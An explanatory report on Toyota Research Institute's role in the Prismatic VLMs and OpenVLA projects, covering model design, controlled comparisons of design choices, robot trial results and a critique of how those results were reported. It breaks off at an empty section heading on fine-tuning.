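# Toyota Research Institute's work on Prismatic VLMs and OpenVLA

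## The two projects, TRI's part in them, and how the models are built

Prismatic VLMs and OpenVLA are research projects from 2024. Prismatic VLMs studied how best to teach a language model to read images, and OpenVLA turned one of the resulting models into an openly available model that controls robot arms. Researchers at Toyota Research Institute (TRI), the carmaker's research company in Los Altos, California, worked on both projects with colleagues at Stanford University. OpenVLA also involved researchers at several other institutions.

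A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and answers in text. For example, a user can show it a photograph of a market stall and ask what the bananas cost, and it can read the price from the sign. Many VLMs came out in 2023, but they differed from one another in several ways at once and had no consistent set of tests, so it was hard to tell which design choices had helped. For *Prismatic VLMs* (2024), Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues trained a series of VLMs that mostly differed from a common starting point in one choice at a time, and scored them on the same twelve benchmarks. They call these models "visually-conditioned language models". They posted the paper in February 2024, and it appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July.

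Kim, Pertsch and colleagues posted *OpenVLA* on 13 June 2024, four months after the Prismatic paper was first posted, and presented it at the Conference on Robot Learning in November. OpenVLA is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is a VLM trained further to output robot movements instead of sentences. They built it by training the Prismatic model with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on about 970,000 recorded robot demonstrations.

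The OpenVLA code also builds on the Prismatic code, and all six Prismatic authors co-wrote the OpenVLA paper. In their earlier discussion of future work, Karamcheti and colleagues had listed robot control among the uses of VLMs and suggested designing the models together with such uses.

### TRI's part

Four of the six Prismatic authors list TRI as an affiliation. Suraj Nair, Ashwin Balakrishna and Thomas Kollar list only TRI, while Siddharth Karamcheti, the first author, lists both Stanford and TRI. Percy Liang and Dorsa Sadigh were at Stanford. Kollar and Sadigh are credited as joint advisers. TRI and the US Office of Naval Research paid for the work, and Karamcheti also held a fellowship from the Open Philanthropy Project.

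TRI holds the copyright on the Prismatic models and released them under the MIT License, which lets anyone reuse them with few conditions. The model card, Toyota Research Institute's *PRISM Models*, says that Toyota supplied none of the training data. Karamcheti and colleagues used public collections of images and text that earlier projects assembled.

TRI's share of OpenVLA is smaller. Six of the eighteen authors list it: Karamcheti (again with Stanford), Balakrishna, Nair, Kollar, Benjamin Burchfiel and Russ Tedrake (with MIT). The two first-listed authors, Moo Jin Kim and Karl Pertsch, do not; their contact addresses are at Stanford and UC Berkeley. Karamcheti comes third, and the paper marks all three as equal contributors. The remaining institutions are Google DeepMind and Physical Intelligence, a robotics start-up. (The conference version lists seventeen authors, because it leaves out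 Grace Lam.)

Kim and colleagues thank TRI for "significant funding and compute resources" but don't give amounts. They also credit Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models with extra computing, Google DeepMind with access to one of its robot models for comparison, and Volkswagen, Physical Intelligence and several US government agencies with further support. TRI was a major backer and supplied a third of the authors, but the first two authors worked elsewhere, so calling OpenVLA "Toyota's model" would be imprecise.

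### How the vision-language model works

Both projects use the same three-part design, which Karamcheti and colleagues took over from earlier VLMs such as LLaVA, an open model from 2023.

The first part is the vision encoder, a network that other researchers have already trained on a very large number of images. It divides the image into small squares called patches. For each patch, it produces one feature vector, which is a list of numbers that describes what the patch shows and, to some extent, its surroundings.

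A language model cannot use these vectors directly. It represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector called an embedding. The image vectors have a different length and come from a network that may never have been trained on text. The second part, the projector, is a small network that converts each image vector into one the language model can use.

The third part is the language model itself. It receives the converted image vectors followed by the embeddings of the user's prompt, as one long sequence, and writes its answer one token at a time. From its side, a patch of the image is just another token in the input. In symbols:

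answer = LM([F(V(image)); embed(prompt)])

Here V is the vision encoder, F is the projector, LM is the language model, and "embed" is the language model's step for turning prompt tokens into vectors. The semicolon means that one sequence follows the other. F converts vectors one by one, so if V produces 256, F also produces 256.

Training uses examples that consist of an image, a prompt and a correct answer. The quantity to minimise, the loss, is

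loss = −log p(correct answer | image, prompt)

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, given the image and the prompt. Since the model writes token by token, this is the same as adding up −log p for each token of the answer, given everything before it. That is why researchers call the method next-token prediction. With natural logarithms, a correct token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. After each batch of examples, the training program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the total. It can adjust all three parts or leave one frozen, meaning unchanged, and the Prismatic experiments compared several such arrangements.

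The version that became OpenVLA has a vision encoder of about 600 million parameters, a two-layer projector, and Llama 2, an open language model from Meta. Llama 2 has seven billion parameters, more than nine tenths of the network's total.

Its vision encoder combines two encoders: SigLIP, trained on images paired with text, and DINOv2, trained on images alone. Both process the same patches, and the program joins their vectors for each patch end to end. This fused encoder gives the projector longer vectors to convert, but the language model receives no more tokens than it would from a single encoder. Karamcheti and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 contributes low-level spatial detail and SigLIP contributes meaning, which would suit a robot that has to both recognise a cup and reach it.

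### What a larger image costs

Both encoders in the fused pair use patches of 14 × 14 pixels. OpenVLA uses images of 224 × 224 pixels, which are 16 patches wide and 16 high, so the language model receives 16 × 16 = 256 image tokens per image.

Doubling the image's side from 224 to 448 pixels gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 tokens, four times as many. The computation needed for attention, the step in which a language model relates the tokens of its input to each other, grows with the number of pairs of tokens, which rises sixteenfold, from about 65,000 to just over a million. Total computation rises by less than that, because other steps in the network grow only in proportion to the number of tokens. At 336 pixels, a common size for VLMs, there are 576 image tokens, and attention takes about five times as much computation as at 224.

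A chatbot does this extra processing once per picture, but a robot has to process a new camera image for each movement or short run of movements, so extra tokens slow it down.

### From answers to movements

The idea of a VLA comes from Google. Until 2023, language models in robotics mostly did the planning. For instance, Google's PaLM-E could take an image of a table and write "move the blue block to the left", which a second, smaller model turned into motor commands (Lee, 2026, *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*). In *Speaking robot*, Google's announcement of the VLA approach, Vanhoucke (2023) compared the older arrangement to a game of telephone between systems.

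Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*, removed the second model. They trained two of Google's VLMs, PaLM-E and PaLI-X, to write the movements themselves, as a string of numbers. Chebotar and Yu (2023), in *RT-2*, a blog post about the same work, give this example:

1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217

The first number is a flag for whether the robot should continue or end the attempt. The next three give the change in the gripper's position along three axes, the three after that give the change in its rotation, and the last gives how far the gripper should open. To get whole numbers, Brohan and colleagues divided the range of each quantity into 256 equal intervals and numbered them. In the RT-2 paper, the position values are displacements from the gripper's current position, although Lee describes them as coordinates that the gripper should move to. If the range is symmetrical around zero,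 a position value of 128 means almost no movement along that axis.

Each interval needs a token in the language model's vocabulary. PaLI-X already had a separate token for every whole number up to 1,000. PaLM-E did not, so the team reassigned its 256 least used tokens. OpenVLA does the same with Llama 2's vocabulary. These reassigned tokens are called action tokens. OpenVLA has no stop flag, so it outputs seven action tokens per movement instead of RT-2's eight.

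The robot then runs in a loop. The program sends the model a camera image and a question of the form "what action should the robot take to pick up the can?" The model outputs its numbers, the arm moves a little, and the program sends a new image with the same question. According to Lee, a single task can take dozens of rounds.

In about 6,000 trials, RT-2 did as well as Google's previous model, RT-1, on tasks from the training data, and succeeded in 62% of unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for RT-1. RT-2 had billions of parameters and RT-1 only 35 million, but size alone probably doesn't explain the gap. When Brohan and colleagues trained a five-billion-parameter version from scratch, without the earlier training on web images and text, it performed very poorly. The web data gave the robot knowledge of objects and words, but no new physical motions. For example, it could push a can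 towards a photograph of Taylor Swift, who appeared nowhere in the robot data.

### Learning from demonstrations

RT-2 and OpenVLA both learned their movements by imitation. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) describes the method as training once, offline, on a fixed set of expert demonstrations. The robot does not practise or receive rewards during training.

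For RT-2's data, people steered 13 robots by remote control through kitchen tasks such as picking up objects and opening drawers, recording more than 130,000 demonstrations over 17 months. Each demonstration is a series of camera images paired with the movements the person made at those moments, and is labelled with a short instruction such as "open drawer". Every step becomes a training example in which the model receives the image and the instruction and learns to predict the recorded movement, written as action tokens. A ten-second demonstration at five movements a second yields fifty examples. The loss given earlier needs no change, since the model predicts movements as text.

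A robot trained by imitation tends to fail when a scene differs from what the demonstrators showed it. Kim and colleagues list unfamiliar objects, clutter and new instructions as typical causes of failure. More demonstrations would help, but people have to spend time recording them. The largest robot datasets hold between 100,000 and about a million demonstrations, while developers of language models can use trillions of tokens from the web. A VLA gets its broad knowledge from web data and learns only the movements from demonstrations.

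*Open X-Embodiment* (2023), a collaboration between 21 institutions, pooled more than a million demonstrations recorded on 22 types of robot. OpenVLA's training data come from this collection.

### Why closed models held other laboratories back

The pooled data were public, but Google had not released the strongest model trained on them, RT-2-X, a version of RT-2 with 55 billion parameters. Outside researchers had limited information about how Google had built such models and in what proportions it had mixed the training data. They could not remove one part of the design or data and retrain the model to see what that part contributed, as Prismatic had let them do with VLMs.

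Outside laboratories also could not fine-tune RT-2-X, meaning train it further on their own demonstrations. A laboratory with a different arm, camera position or task usually needs to do this before a VLA works well enough to use. Fine-tuning requires access to the model's weights, or a service that will train them on request. Google DeepMind gave the OpenVLA team early access to RT-2-X through an interface that accepted images and instructions and returned movements, but it offered no fine-tuning. The team could therefore compare the two models without further training, but had to leave RT-2-X out of its tests on new robot set-ups.

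Size was another obstacle. The 55-billion-parameter RT-2 ran on a cluster of Google's own chips in a data centre and sent one to three movements a second over the network. Brohan and colleagues listed the small number of available VLMs as a limitation of their approach. They hoped that more open models would appear and that owners of closed ones would allow fine-tuning.

Smaller open robot models existed, such as Octo, which has 93 million parameters. Octo could control several types of robot and be fine-tuned, but it was not built on a large VLM. A later review, *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), describes reproducibility as a major barrier in VLA research until OpenVLA, which it calls the first fully open model of its size.

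Kim and colleagues released OpenVLA's weights, its training code and the details of its robot data, so another laboratory can repeat the step from Prismatic to OpenVLA. The term "fully open" applies less well to the underlying components, SigLIP, DINOv2 and Llama 2, which anyone can download but whose makers have not released the training data.

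## Controlled comparisons of design choices in Prismatic VLMs

Most of the evidence for the vision-language design inside OpenVLA comes from the Prismatic experiments. Karamcheti and colleagues first rebuilt LLaVA v1.5 with their own code, which gave them a familiar baseline and a check on the code. At seven billion parameters, their copy scored 76.8 on VQAv2, a general test of answering questions about images, against 76.5 for the original. Other scores matched less closely, with the copy five points better at locating objects and three points worse on VizWiz, a test that includes unanswerable questions. Two models built to the same recipe can evidently differ by that much, so a shift of two or three points after a single design change may not be due to that change.

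### How the comparisons work

The baseline uses the CLIP encoder with images of 336 × 336 pixels and Vicuña v1.5, a version of Llama 2 tuned for conversation. LLaVA's developers first trained the projector alone on 558,000 captioned images, then trained the projector and language model together on 665,000 examples of instructions and answers. Karamcheti and colleagues kept the random starting weights and the order of the examples the same when they tested the effect of a single change.

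The twelve benchmarks fall into three groups:

- **Open questions.** VQAv2 and VizWiz test general understanding, GQA tests spatial reasoning, and TextVQA tests reading labels and signs.
- **Locating objects.** The model receives a description such as "guy in white shirt" and writes the coordinates of a box around that person. On RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg, an answer counts as correct if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes is at least half of the total area they cover. OCID-Ref, which comes from robotics and shows cluttered scenes, requires only a quarter.
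- **Fixed choices.** VSR has true-or-false statements about spatial relations, TallyQA tests counting, POPE asks whether an object is present, and AI2D asks about scientific diagrams.

A point on one benchmark may be harder to gain than a point on another, so the team converted every result to a Z-score:

z = (score − mean) / standard deviation

Each benchmark score is converted to a z-score using the mean and standard deviation of all the models on that benchmark. A model's overall score is its average z-score across the twelve benchmarks. For each design choice, the team used a one-sided t-test to compare models with and without the change. They counted a difference as significant at p < 0.01, meaning that a difference at least that large would occur less than 1% of the time if the change had no effect.

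The strict threshold of 0.01 makes sense because the paper reports twelve such tests. If the tests were independent and none of the changes had any effect, a threshold of 0.05 would produce at least one false positive 46% of the time, compared with 11% at 0.01. But the published tables give one training run per configuration, so the tests can't show whether a result would hold with a different random seed. Three of the twelve benchmarks are versions of RefCOCO, so locating objects counts heavily in the average.

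The table below shows three of the twelve scores before and after each change, for models with seven billion parameters. The p-values are for the overall comparison, which may include other pairs of models.

| Change | RefCOCO | TextVQA | VizWiz | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the separate projector stage | 60.5 → 64.1 | 46.4 → 44.5 | 51.3 → 54.3 | 0.0056 |
| Train the vision encoder too | 64.1 → 42.6 | 44.5 → 38.3 | 54.3 → 55.3 | 0.0038 |
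| Raise resolution from 224 to 336 pixels (CLIP) | 59.9 → 64.1 | 36.6 → 44.5 | 54.5 → 54.3 | 0.0006 |
| Stretch images instead of padding them (CLIP) | 64.1 → 65.3 | 44.5 → 49.7 | 54.3 → 56.0 | 0.0176 |
| Add DINOv2 to SigLIP | 61.4 → 73.9 | 54.9 → 52.2 | 57.5 → 61.1 | 0.0016 |
| Add DINOv2 to CLIP | 65.3 → 71.1 | 49.7 → 15.7 | 56.0 → 55.3 | 0.373 |
| Use Llama 2 instead of Vicuña | 64.1 → 65.2 | 44.5 → 44.9 | 54.3 → 56.0 | 0.349 |
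| Use Mistral instead of Llama 2 | 65.2 → 71.1 | 44.9 → 44.4 | 56.0 → 55.3 | 0.031 |
| Train for two epochs instead of one | 64.1 → 71.2 | 44.5 → 46.1 | 54.3 → 55.2 | 0.0050 |
| Add two more datasets | 64.1 → 64.9 | 44.5 → 46.9 | 54.3 → 56.0 | 0.0146 |
| Remove text-only chats (Llama 2) | 65.2 → 64.3 | 44.9 → 45.5 | 56.0 → 43.6 | 0.137 |

### Which parts to train

Skipping the separate projector stage improved the overall score, although the TextVQA score fell by two points. Skipping the stage also cut training compute by 20–25% and made the 558,000 captioned images unnecessary. The team therefore dropped it from the baseline for all later experiments.

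Training the vision encoder along with the rest of the model hurt performance the most. RefCOCO scores fell from 64.1 with a frozen encoder to 42.6 with a trained one, and to 19.2 when the team also kept the two-stage procedure. OCID-Ref scores fell from 44.6 to 33.4 and 16.4 in the same two settings. These losses are far larger than the gap between LLaVA and the team's reproduction of it. Scores on general questions fell less, with VQAv2 down by three or four points and VizWiz up slightly.

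Karamcheti and colleagues suggest that the training data may have been too small or too uniform, or that learning to produce text does little to make an encoder keep fine visual detail. They also point to Fuyu-8B, whose developers trained the whole model with good results. All the single-stage runs used the same learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. A lower rate for the encoder might have avoided some of the loss.

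### Encoders and images

The team compared four encoders at 224 pixels: CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and a network trained to classify images. CLIP and SigLIP, which were trained on images paired with text, did much better than the other two (p = 0.00000007). The difference may come from the text or from the images, since the training data for CLIP and SigLIP also included sketches, diagrams and other web images that the other two were not trained on.

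DINOv2 was the worst of the four encoders at locating objects, scoring 28.7 on RefCOCO against 59.9 for CLIP. Yet adding it to SigLIP gave the best locating scores in the study, raising OCID-Ref from 41.5 to 52.8. Perhaps the language model can use DINOv2's spatial detail only when other features identify the objects. Adding DINOv2 also lowered the score for reading text by almost three points. This looks like a good tradeoff for a robot arm, which has to find objects far more often than read signs.

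But the benefit of adding DINOv2 depends on the other encoder. When the team added it to CLIP, the TextVQA score fell from 49.7 to 15.7 and the overall gain was not significant. *Prismatic VLMs* reports in its introduction that fused encoders bring improvements "across the board", but correctly identifies the CLIP pairing as an exception in its results section.

Most photographs aren't square, but the encoders take square input. Cropping the edges lowered RefCOCO scores by about ten points. LLaVA pads the image with blank strips, which fill 44% of the square for a 16:9 picture. Stretching the image worked slightly better than padding it when the encoder was CLIP, and about equally well when it was SigLIP. The team described the advantage as not statistically significant, but used stretching in its final models.

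Higher resolution gave a clearer benefit, most of all for reading text in images. With SigLIP, the TextVQA score rose from 40.5 at 224 pixels to 52.7 at 384. The drawback is that the model has to process more image tokens.

### Language models, training time and data

Karamcheti and colleagues found no significant advantage in starting from a language model already tuned for conversation, as many VLM developers do. In their sample conversations, the version built on Vicuña, a conversation-tuned model, was wordier and more prone to invent details, such as a knife in a man's hand. These few selected examples are much weaker evidence than the benchmark scores. Mistral, a language model that beats Llama 2 on text and programming tests, didn't give a significantly better VLM either, although it scored six points higher on RefCOCO.

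VSR contributes little to several of the comparisons. Sixteen models, including the original LLaVA v1.5, scored exactly 51.47 on it. Always choosing the more common of the two answers would score about the same, so these models were probably giving the same answer to every question. They include the models for all four encoders in the 224-pixel comparison, which leaves eleven informative benchmarks for that comparison.

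Training for a second epoch (a second pass through the data) helped significantly, especially with locating objects. A third added little.

The two extra datasets were LVIS-Instruct-4V, whose examples OpenAI's GPT-4V wrote, and LRV-Instruct, which adds charts, diagrams and news images. The authors report that these data improve performance, and they write in their summary that diverse data and longer training "significantly boost performance". But the data result (p = 0.0146) misses their own threshold for statistical significance. It is only slightly stronger than the result for stretching images (p = 0.0176), which they declined to call significant.

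The final models use single-stage training, the fused DINOv2 and SigLIP encoder, stretched images, Llama 2, the extra data and two epochs. The team also trained controlled versions with the same data and training budget as LLaVA v1.5. The seven-billion-parameter controlled version beats LLaVA on all twelve benchmarks, which is good evidence that the design itself helps.

Karamcheti and colleagues also claim that their models "strictly outperform" LLaVA v1.5. The full-data model with the fused encoder and seven billion parameters does so on eleven benchmarks, but on VizWiz it scored 52.8, against 54.2 for LLaVA and 59.8 for the controlled version. The extra data and training seem to have hurt its VizWiz score. At 13 billion parameters, they report that the full-data model leads LLaVA on VizWiz, 58.0 to 56.7.

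### What the text-only chats were doing

LLaVA's training data include 40,000 text-only conversations that ChatGPT users had uploaded to a site called ShareGPT. Many contain toxic or inappropriate requests, followed by ChatGPT's refusals. Karamcheti and colleagues retrained the models without these conversations to test whether they hurt performance. The overall score rose slightly, but not significantly.

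They then gave the models openly offensive prompts about race, foreigners and gender. A model built on base Llama 2 without the chats produced plainly racist answers. With the chats in its training data, it showed at least minimal safeguards. The effect was strongest for base language models, which have no earlier training in conversation. The authors call their testing "cursory" and give an example rather than a rate, so the experiment doesn't show how often the failure occurs.

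The benchmark average also obscures a large drop on VizWiz. Without the chats, the Llama 2 model's score fell from 56.0 to 43.6, and the Vicuña model's fell from 54.3 to 44.8. Karamcheti and colleagues don't discuss this drop. A plausible explanation is that ChatGPT's refusals in the chats had trained the models to decline to answer, which is the right response to VizWiz's unanswerable questions.

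VizWiz is a noisy test. Keh, Mercat and colleagues (2025) found in *Should VLMs be Pre-trained with Image Data?* that scores varied by several points between random starts, and that their models often wrote "I don't know" where the scoring accepts only "unanswerable". Still, drops of twelve and ten points in two models are probably too large to be noise alone. Removing the chats may have changed the models' wording, how often they decline to answer, or both.

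### Releases and the case for openness

TRI and Stanford released the training code, a separate evaluation suite covering the twelve benchmarks, and all 49 models. The release notes by Karamcheti and colleagues give the settings needed to repeat each run, including the order of the training examples. The controlled model with seven billion parameters trains in under nine hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips, so a university laboratory could repeat many of these comparisons.

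The MIT License covers both the code and the models, but according to the release notes, the models may inherit restrictions from their training data and underlying language models. Models built on Llama 2 fall under Meta's licence, which permits commercial use but has its own conditions.

The 49 models include the ones that gave racist answers. Karamcheti and colleagues argue that building VLMs with open data, code and evaluations is "strictly beneficial" for researchers and the public, because outsiders need access to find and reduce the risks. In the same statement, they acknowledge that their models can produce toxic text even with the safety data, and that unusual or hostile images may trigger it. They also acknowledge that the training images and text are heavily skewed towards American English and Western culture, and that the models hallucinate objects and may build on these errors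 later in a conversation.

These concessions make the word "strictly" questionable, because any harm from a release has to be weighed against its benefits. The toxic models in particular probably add little harm, since anyone with the public code and data could make one by leaving out the chats. The release also gives researchers a pair of models that differ only in the safety data, which is useful for studying the effects of that data.

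### When images should enter training

Every Prismatic model starts from a language model that has already been trained. Keh and colleagues (nine of the eleven authors list TRI as an affiliation) studied whether images should be introduced earlier, before the language model's training is complete. They trained 300 models, and their main experiments used a language model with 1.4 billion parameters.

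They took saved copies of this model from 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the way through its training on 4.3 trillion tokens of text, along with an untrained version. They trained each for another 28 billion tokens, 90% text and 10% image captions, then fine-tuned it on LLaVA's instruction data with the Prismatic code. The 80% copy did best, beating the finished model by about two percentage points on average across six image benchmarks.

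The timing of the images may not fully explain the result. Developers normally lower the learning rate gradually during training. The 80% copy could continue on its original schedule, but the finished model's rate had become so low that the team had to raise it again. Keh and colleagues acknowledge that this could affect the comparison. Their result supports continuing an unfinished run over restarting a finished one, but it is weaker evidence about the images themselves.

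They also varied the data mixture and found that, at this size, 10–20% of the tokens should come from images. Mixing in instruction data before the fine-tuning stage lowered image scores. When training started from an untrained language model, adding images lowered both image and text scores, though that run was short, at 28 billion tokens. Two to four epochs of fine-tuning worked best for image tasks, which fits Prismatic's finding that one epoch is too few.

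An appendix to *Should VLMs be Pre-trained with Image Data?* reports a similar result at seven billion parameters. A model that received captions from about halfway through its text training scored 64.2 on RefCOCO and 46.8 on TextVQA. A model that had finished its text training and then received only more text before fine-tuning scored 58.9 and 41.6. Because the second model received no captions, the comparison shows a benefit from captions but not how much of it came from adding them early.

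### Later tests of frozen and fused encoders

Keh and colleagues also retested freezing the vision encoder, using language models with 79 million parameters. They write that unfrozen encoders did significantly worse, and they kept theirs frozen from then on. But their table shows the reverse, with unfrozen encoders scoring 68.6 to 71.0 on VQAv2 and frozen ones scoring 58.7 to 60.9. Either the table's labels are swapped or the text is wrong, so the experiment can't be used as evidence for or against freezing. They also name two 2024 projects, Cambrian-1 and PaliGemma, whose developers reached the opposite conclusion from Prismatic.

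Newer results on whether to freeze the encoder remain divided. *Semi-off-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Language Slow-Thinking Reasoning* (2025) reports better average scores with a frozen encoder when training 38-billion-parameter VLMs to reason at length. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) describes the published comparisons for VLMs as mixed. Its own experiment found a large benefit from training the encoder, but the model produces vectors for search rather than written answers. Results for robot control also conflict. *VLM4VLA* (2026) reports far lower task success with frozen encoders, while *MAPS* (2025) reports that freezing generally helps models of the OpenVLA family. Prismatic's result is therefore best read as specific to its own conditions, which included well under a million training examples and one learning rate for the whole network.

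Freezing the vision encoder is still common. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained 210 VLMs to compare 70 encoders, all of them frozen. They also kept LLaVA's separate projector stage, which Prismatic had found unnecessary. They were looking for a low-compute way to predict the best encoder, so their study doesn't test either choice.

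On fused encoders, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Redundancy in Multimodal Large Language Models with Multiple Vision Encoders*, took VLMs with two to five encoders and replaced the output of individual encoders with zeros. They measured each encoder's contribution as

(accuracy with all encoders − accuracy without this one) / accuracy with all encoders

Much of the extra capacity was redundant. On most tasks other than reading text and charts, versions with one or two encoders kept over 90% of the full model's score. Some encoders lowered performance. In one version of Cambrian-1, SigLIP's contribution to tasks that depend on close looking was −16%. For text and charts, a single encoder sometimes accounted for more than 90% of the accuracy.

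This is mainly evidence against using four or five encoders, and Prismatic used two. Some of the two-encoder models that Wang and colleagues tested relied on both encoders about equally, while others depended heavily on one. That is consistent with the contrast between Prismatic's SigLIP and CLIP pairings. Keh and colleagues tried Prismatic's combination and found that it raised image-task scores only slightly, from 46.1 to 47.0 points above chance, and slightly lowered text scores. They used SigLIP alone for most of their experiments because it was simpler.

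## OpenVLA's training and its trials on physical robots

Prismatic-7B could describe a picture of a robot arm but could not control one. Kim and colleagues turned it into a controller by reassigning 256 entries in its vocabulary to represent robot actions and training it on robot demonstrations. They did not add any parts to the network.

### How a movement becomes seven tokens

Like RT-2, OpenVLA divides each of the seven dimensions of a movement into 256 equal intervals. Kim and colleagues set these intervals to cover the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data. RT-2's developers had used the full range, from the smallest value to the largest, so a few extreme movements could make every interval wider and less precise.

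Here is an invented example. Suppose the two percentiles for sideways movement are −0.02 and 0.02 metres. Each interval is then

0.04 m / 256 = 0.00015625 m

wide, or about 0.16 mm. A movement of 0.0051 m lies 0.0251 m above the bottom of the range, and

0.0251 / 0.00015625 = 160.64

so it falls in interval 160, counting from 0. The middle of that interval is about 0.00508 m, so the rounding error is only about 0.02 mm. But if the data also contained two faulty recordings at −0.5 and 0.5 m, and the team had used the full range, each interval would be almost 4 mm wide.

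Llama 2's vocabulary has only 100 spare entries for new tokens, so the team had to overwrite existing ones. The training loss counts only the action tokens. At run time, the program converts these tokens back into physical movements using statistics from a robot dataset that the user has to name, so the same token can mean different distances on different robots. In *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kim and colleagues later replaced the tokens with continuous values.

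### Data and training

By early 2024, Open X-Embodiment had grown to more than 70 datasets and two million demonstrations. Kim and colleagues kept datasets that showed a single arm from at least one outside camera and recorded movements of its gripper. The final mixture had 27 datasets and about 970,000 demonstrations. The team mostly used the sampling weights from Octo, which favoured datasets with varied tasks and scenes. About a quarter of the mixture came from the two types of robot on which they later tested the model without further training.

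The OpenVLA researchers also tried adding DROID, a newer and very varied dataset, at 10% of the training mixture. The model continued to predict DROID's movements poorly, so they dropped the dataset for the last third of training to protect the final model. They suggest that learning DROID may require giving it a larger share of the mixture or using a larger model.

Training ran for 27 epochs, whereas language models and VLMs usually get one or two. In the team's tests, the robot kept improving until the model predicted more than 95% of the action tokens in its training data correctly. The final run took 14 days on 64 A100 chips, or about 21,500 chip-hours, roughly 300 times what the controlled seven-billion-parameter Prismatic model needed. OpenVLA's project page gives 15 days. The finished model needs 15 GB of memory and produces about six movements a second on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics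 card.

The team settled several design choices in smaller experiments with BridgeData V2, a dataset recorded on the WidowX, a small, low-cost robot arm. Controllers built on Prismatic succeeded about ten percentage points more often than those built on LLaVA. Raising the resolution from 224 to 384 pixels tripled the training time without improving performance, although it had clearly helped Prismatic answer questions about images. Tasks such as picking up an aubergine probably depend less on being able to read small text.

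### Trials without further training

Kim and colleagues compared OpenVLA with three earlier models on two robots. RT-2-X, Google's closed model, has 55 billion parameters. RT-1-X and Octo are far smaller and don't build on a VLM. Octo produces movements by diffusion, starting from random numbers and refining them step by step.

Each model made 170 attempts, or rollouts, across 17 tasks on the WidowX and 60 rollouts across 12 tasks on Google's mobile robot. All models started from the same arrangements of objects. The table gives success rates in percent, with standard errors.

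| Model | WidowX | Google robot |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 70.6 ± 3.2 | 85.0 ± 4.6 |
| RT-2-X | 50.6 ± 3.5 | 78.3 ± 5.4 |
| Octo | 20.0 ± 2.6 | 26.7 ± 5.8 |
| RT-1-X | 18.5 ± 2.7 | 33.3 ± 6.1 |

The paper reports as its main result that OpenVLA beat RT-2-X by 16.5 percentage points across 29 tasks. That figure pools all the rollouts, with OpenVLA succeeding in 171 of 230 (74.3%) and RT-2-X in 133 (57.8%). Pooling gives the WidowX almost three quarters of the weight. The lead is 14.5 points if every task counts equally and 13.3 if both robots do.

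OpenVLA's lead on the WidowX is over four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Its lead on the Google robot is smaller than the standard error, and Kim and colleagues describe the two models as comparable there. The Google robot lead comes entirely from tasks under familiar conditions. With new objects, backgrounds or instructions, each model succeeded in 29 of 35 rollouts.

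OpenVLA's lead on the WidowX is also uneven, as the number of successes in each group of tasks shows:

| What the WidowX tasks varied | Rollouts | RT-2-X | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance and distracting objects | 50 | 26 | 43.5 |
| Positions and heights | 20 | 11 | 12 |
| Sizes and shapes | 30 | 8 | 23 |
| Unfamiliar objects and instructions ("semantic") | 40 | 15.5 | 14.5 |
| Which of two objects to handle | 30 | 25.5 | 27 |

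The appearance and shape groups account for nearly all of the difference. RT-2-X was slightly ahead on semantic tasks, and on the Google robot it moved a can to a photograph of Taylor Swift in three of five attempts, compared with two for OpenVLA. Kim and colleagues expected this because RT-2-X learned from more web data and continued to train on some of it while learning to control robots, whereas OpenVLA trained only on robot data at that stage. Their explanation is plausible, but a difference of one success in each comparison is too small to support it.

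The half points in the table are partial credit. Eight of the 17 WidowX tasks allowed it, often just for moving towards the correct object, so the "success rates" overstate how often the robot completed the task. Partial credit can also distort comparisons between tasks. RT-2-X scored 4.5 out of 10 at putting a carrot on a raised plate, a task that allowed partial credit, but 1 out of 10 with the plate at its normal height, for which the scoring rules list none.

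Kim and colleagues also chose the tasks and scored their own model. They rebuilt the WidowX's toy sink in a new location with different objects, including a handmade paper pot. In the original recordings from that sink, the gripper started directly above its target, but in 16 of the 17 test tasks it started elsewhere. They acknowledge that these changes made the trials harder than those in earlier papers and lowered the scores of RT-1-X and Octo. Such changes are reasonable when testing a model meant to cope with unfamiliar scenes, but a different choice of tasks could have produced a different gap between the models.

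### What explains the lead over RT-2-X

*OpenVLA: An Open-Source Vision-Language-Action Model* attributes OpenVLA's advantage over RT-2-X to more demonstrations (970,000 against 350,000), cleaner data and the fused vision encoder. RT-2-X was closed, so the researchers could not retrain it to measure each effect.

Data cleaning mattered most on the WidowX. Every demonstration in the original BridgeData V2 began with a step with no movement, and models trained on it often learned to freeze. Kim and colleagues deleted these first steps before training OpenVLA. RT-2-X had been trained on the uncleaned data, so they always had it carry out its second most likely movement, as its own developers had done. This helped a lot, but they believe retraining RT-2-X on cleaned data would have helped more. Some of OpenVLA's 20-point lead on this robot may therefore come from the fault in RT-2-X's training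 data.

To test the other two causes, the team retrained its own model and ran each version on eight of the WidowX tasks, for 80 rollouts per version. The full OpenVLA scored 76.3%. A version trained only on BridgeData V2 scored 45.6%, and removing DINOv2 from that version lowered the score to 40.6%. The 30.7-point drop from training only on BridgeData V2 is strong evidence that varied robot data help. The 5-point drop from removing DINOv2 is smaller than its standard error of about eight points, so the benefit of the fused encoder is uncertain. This also weakens the team's suggestion that the fused encoder explains Prismatic's lead over LLaVA.

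An earlier version of OpenVLA, which used SigLIP alone and Octo's original data mixture, scored 71.3% on the same eight tasks, only five points below the final model.

The comparison with Octo shows that the amount of robot data does not fully explain a model's performance. Octo's developers trained it on 800,000 demonstrations, according to *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation*, yet it did far worse than RT-2-X, which had fewer than half as many. RT-2-X's web training probably helped, but RT-2-X is also almost 600 times larger than Octo.

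### Fine-tuning on a new arm

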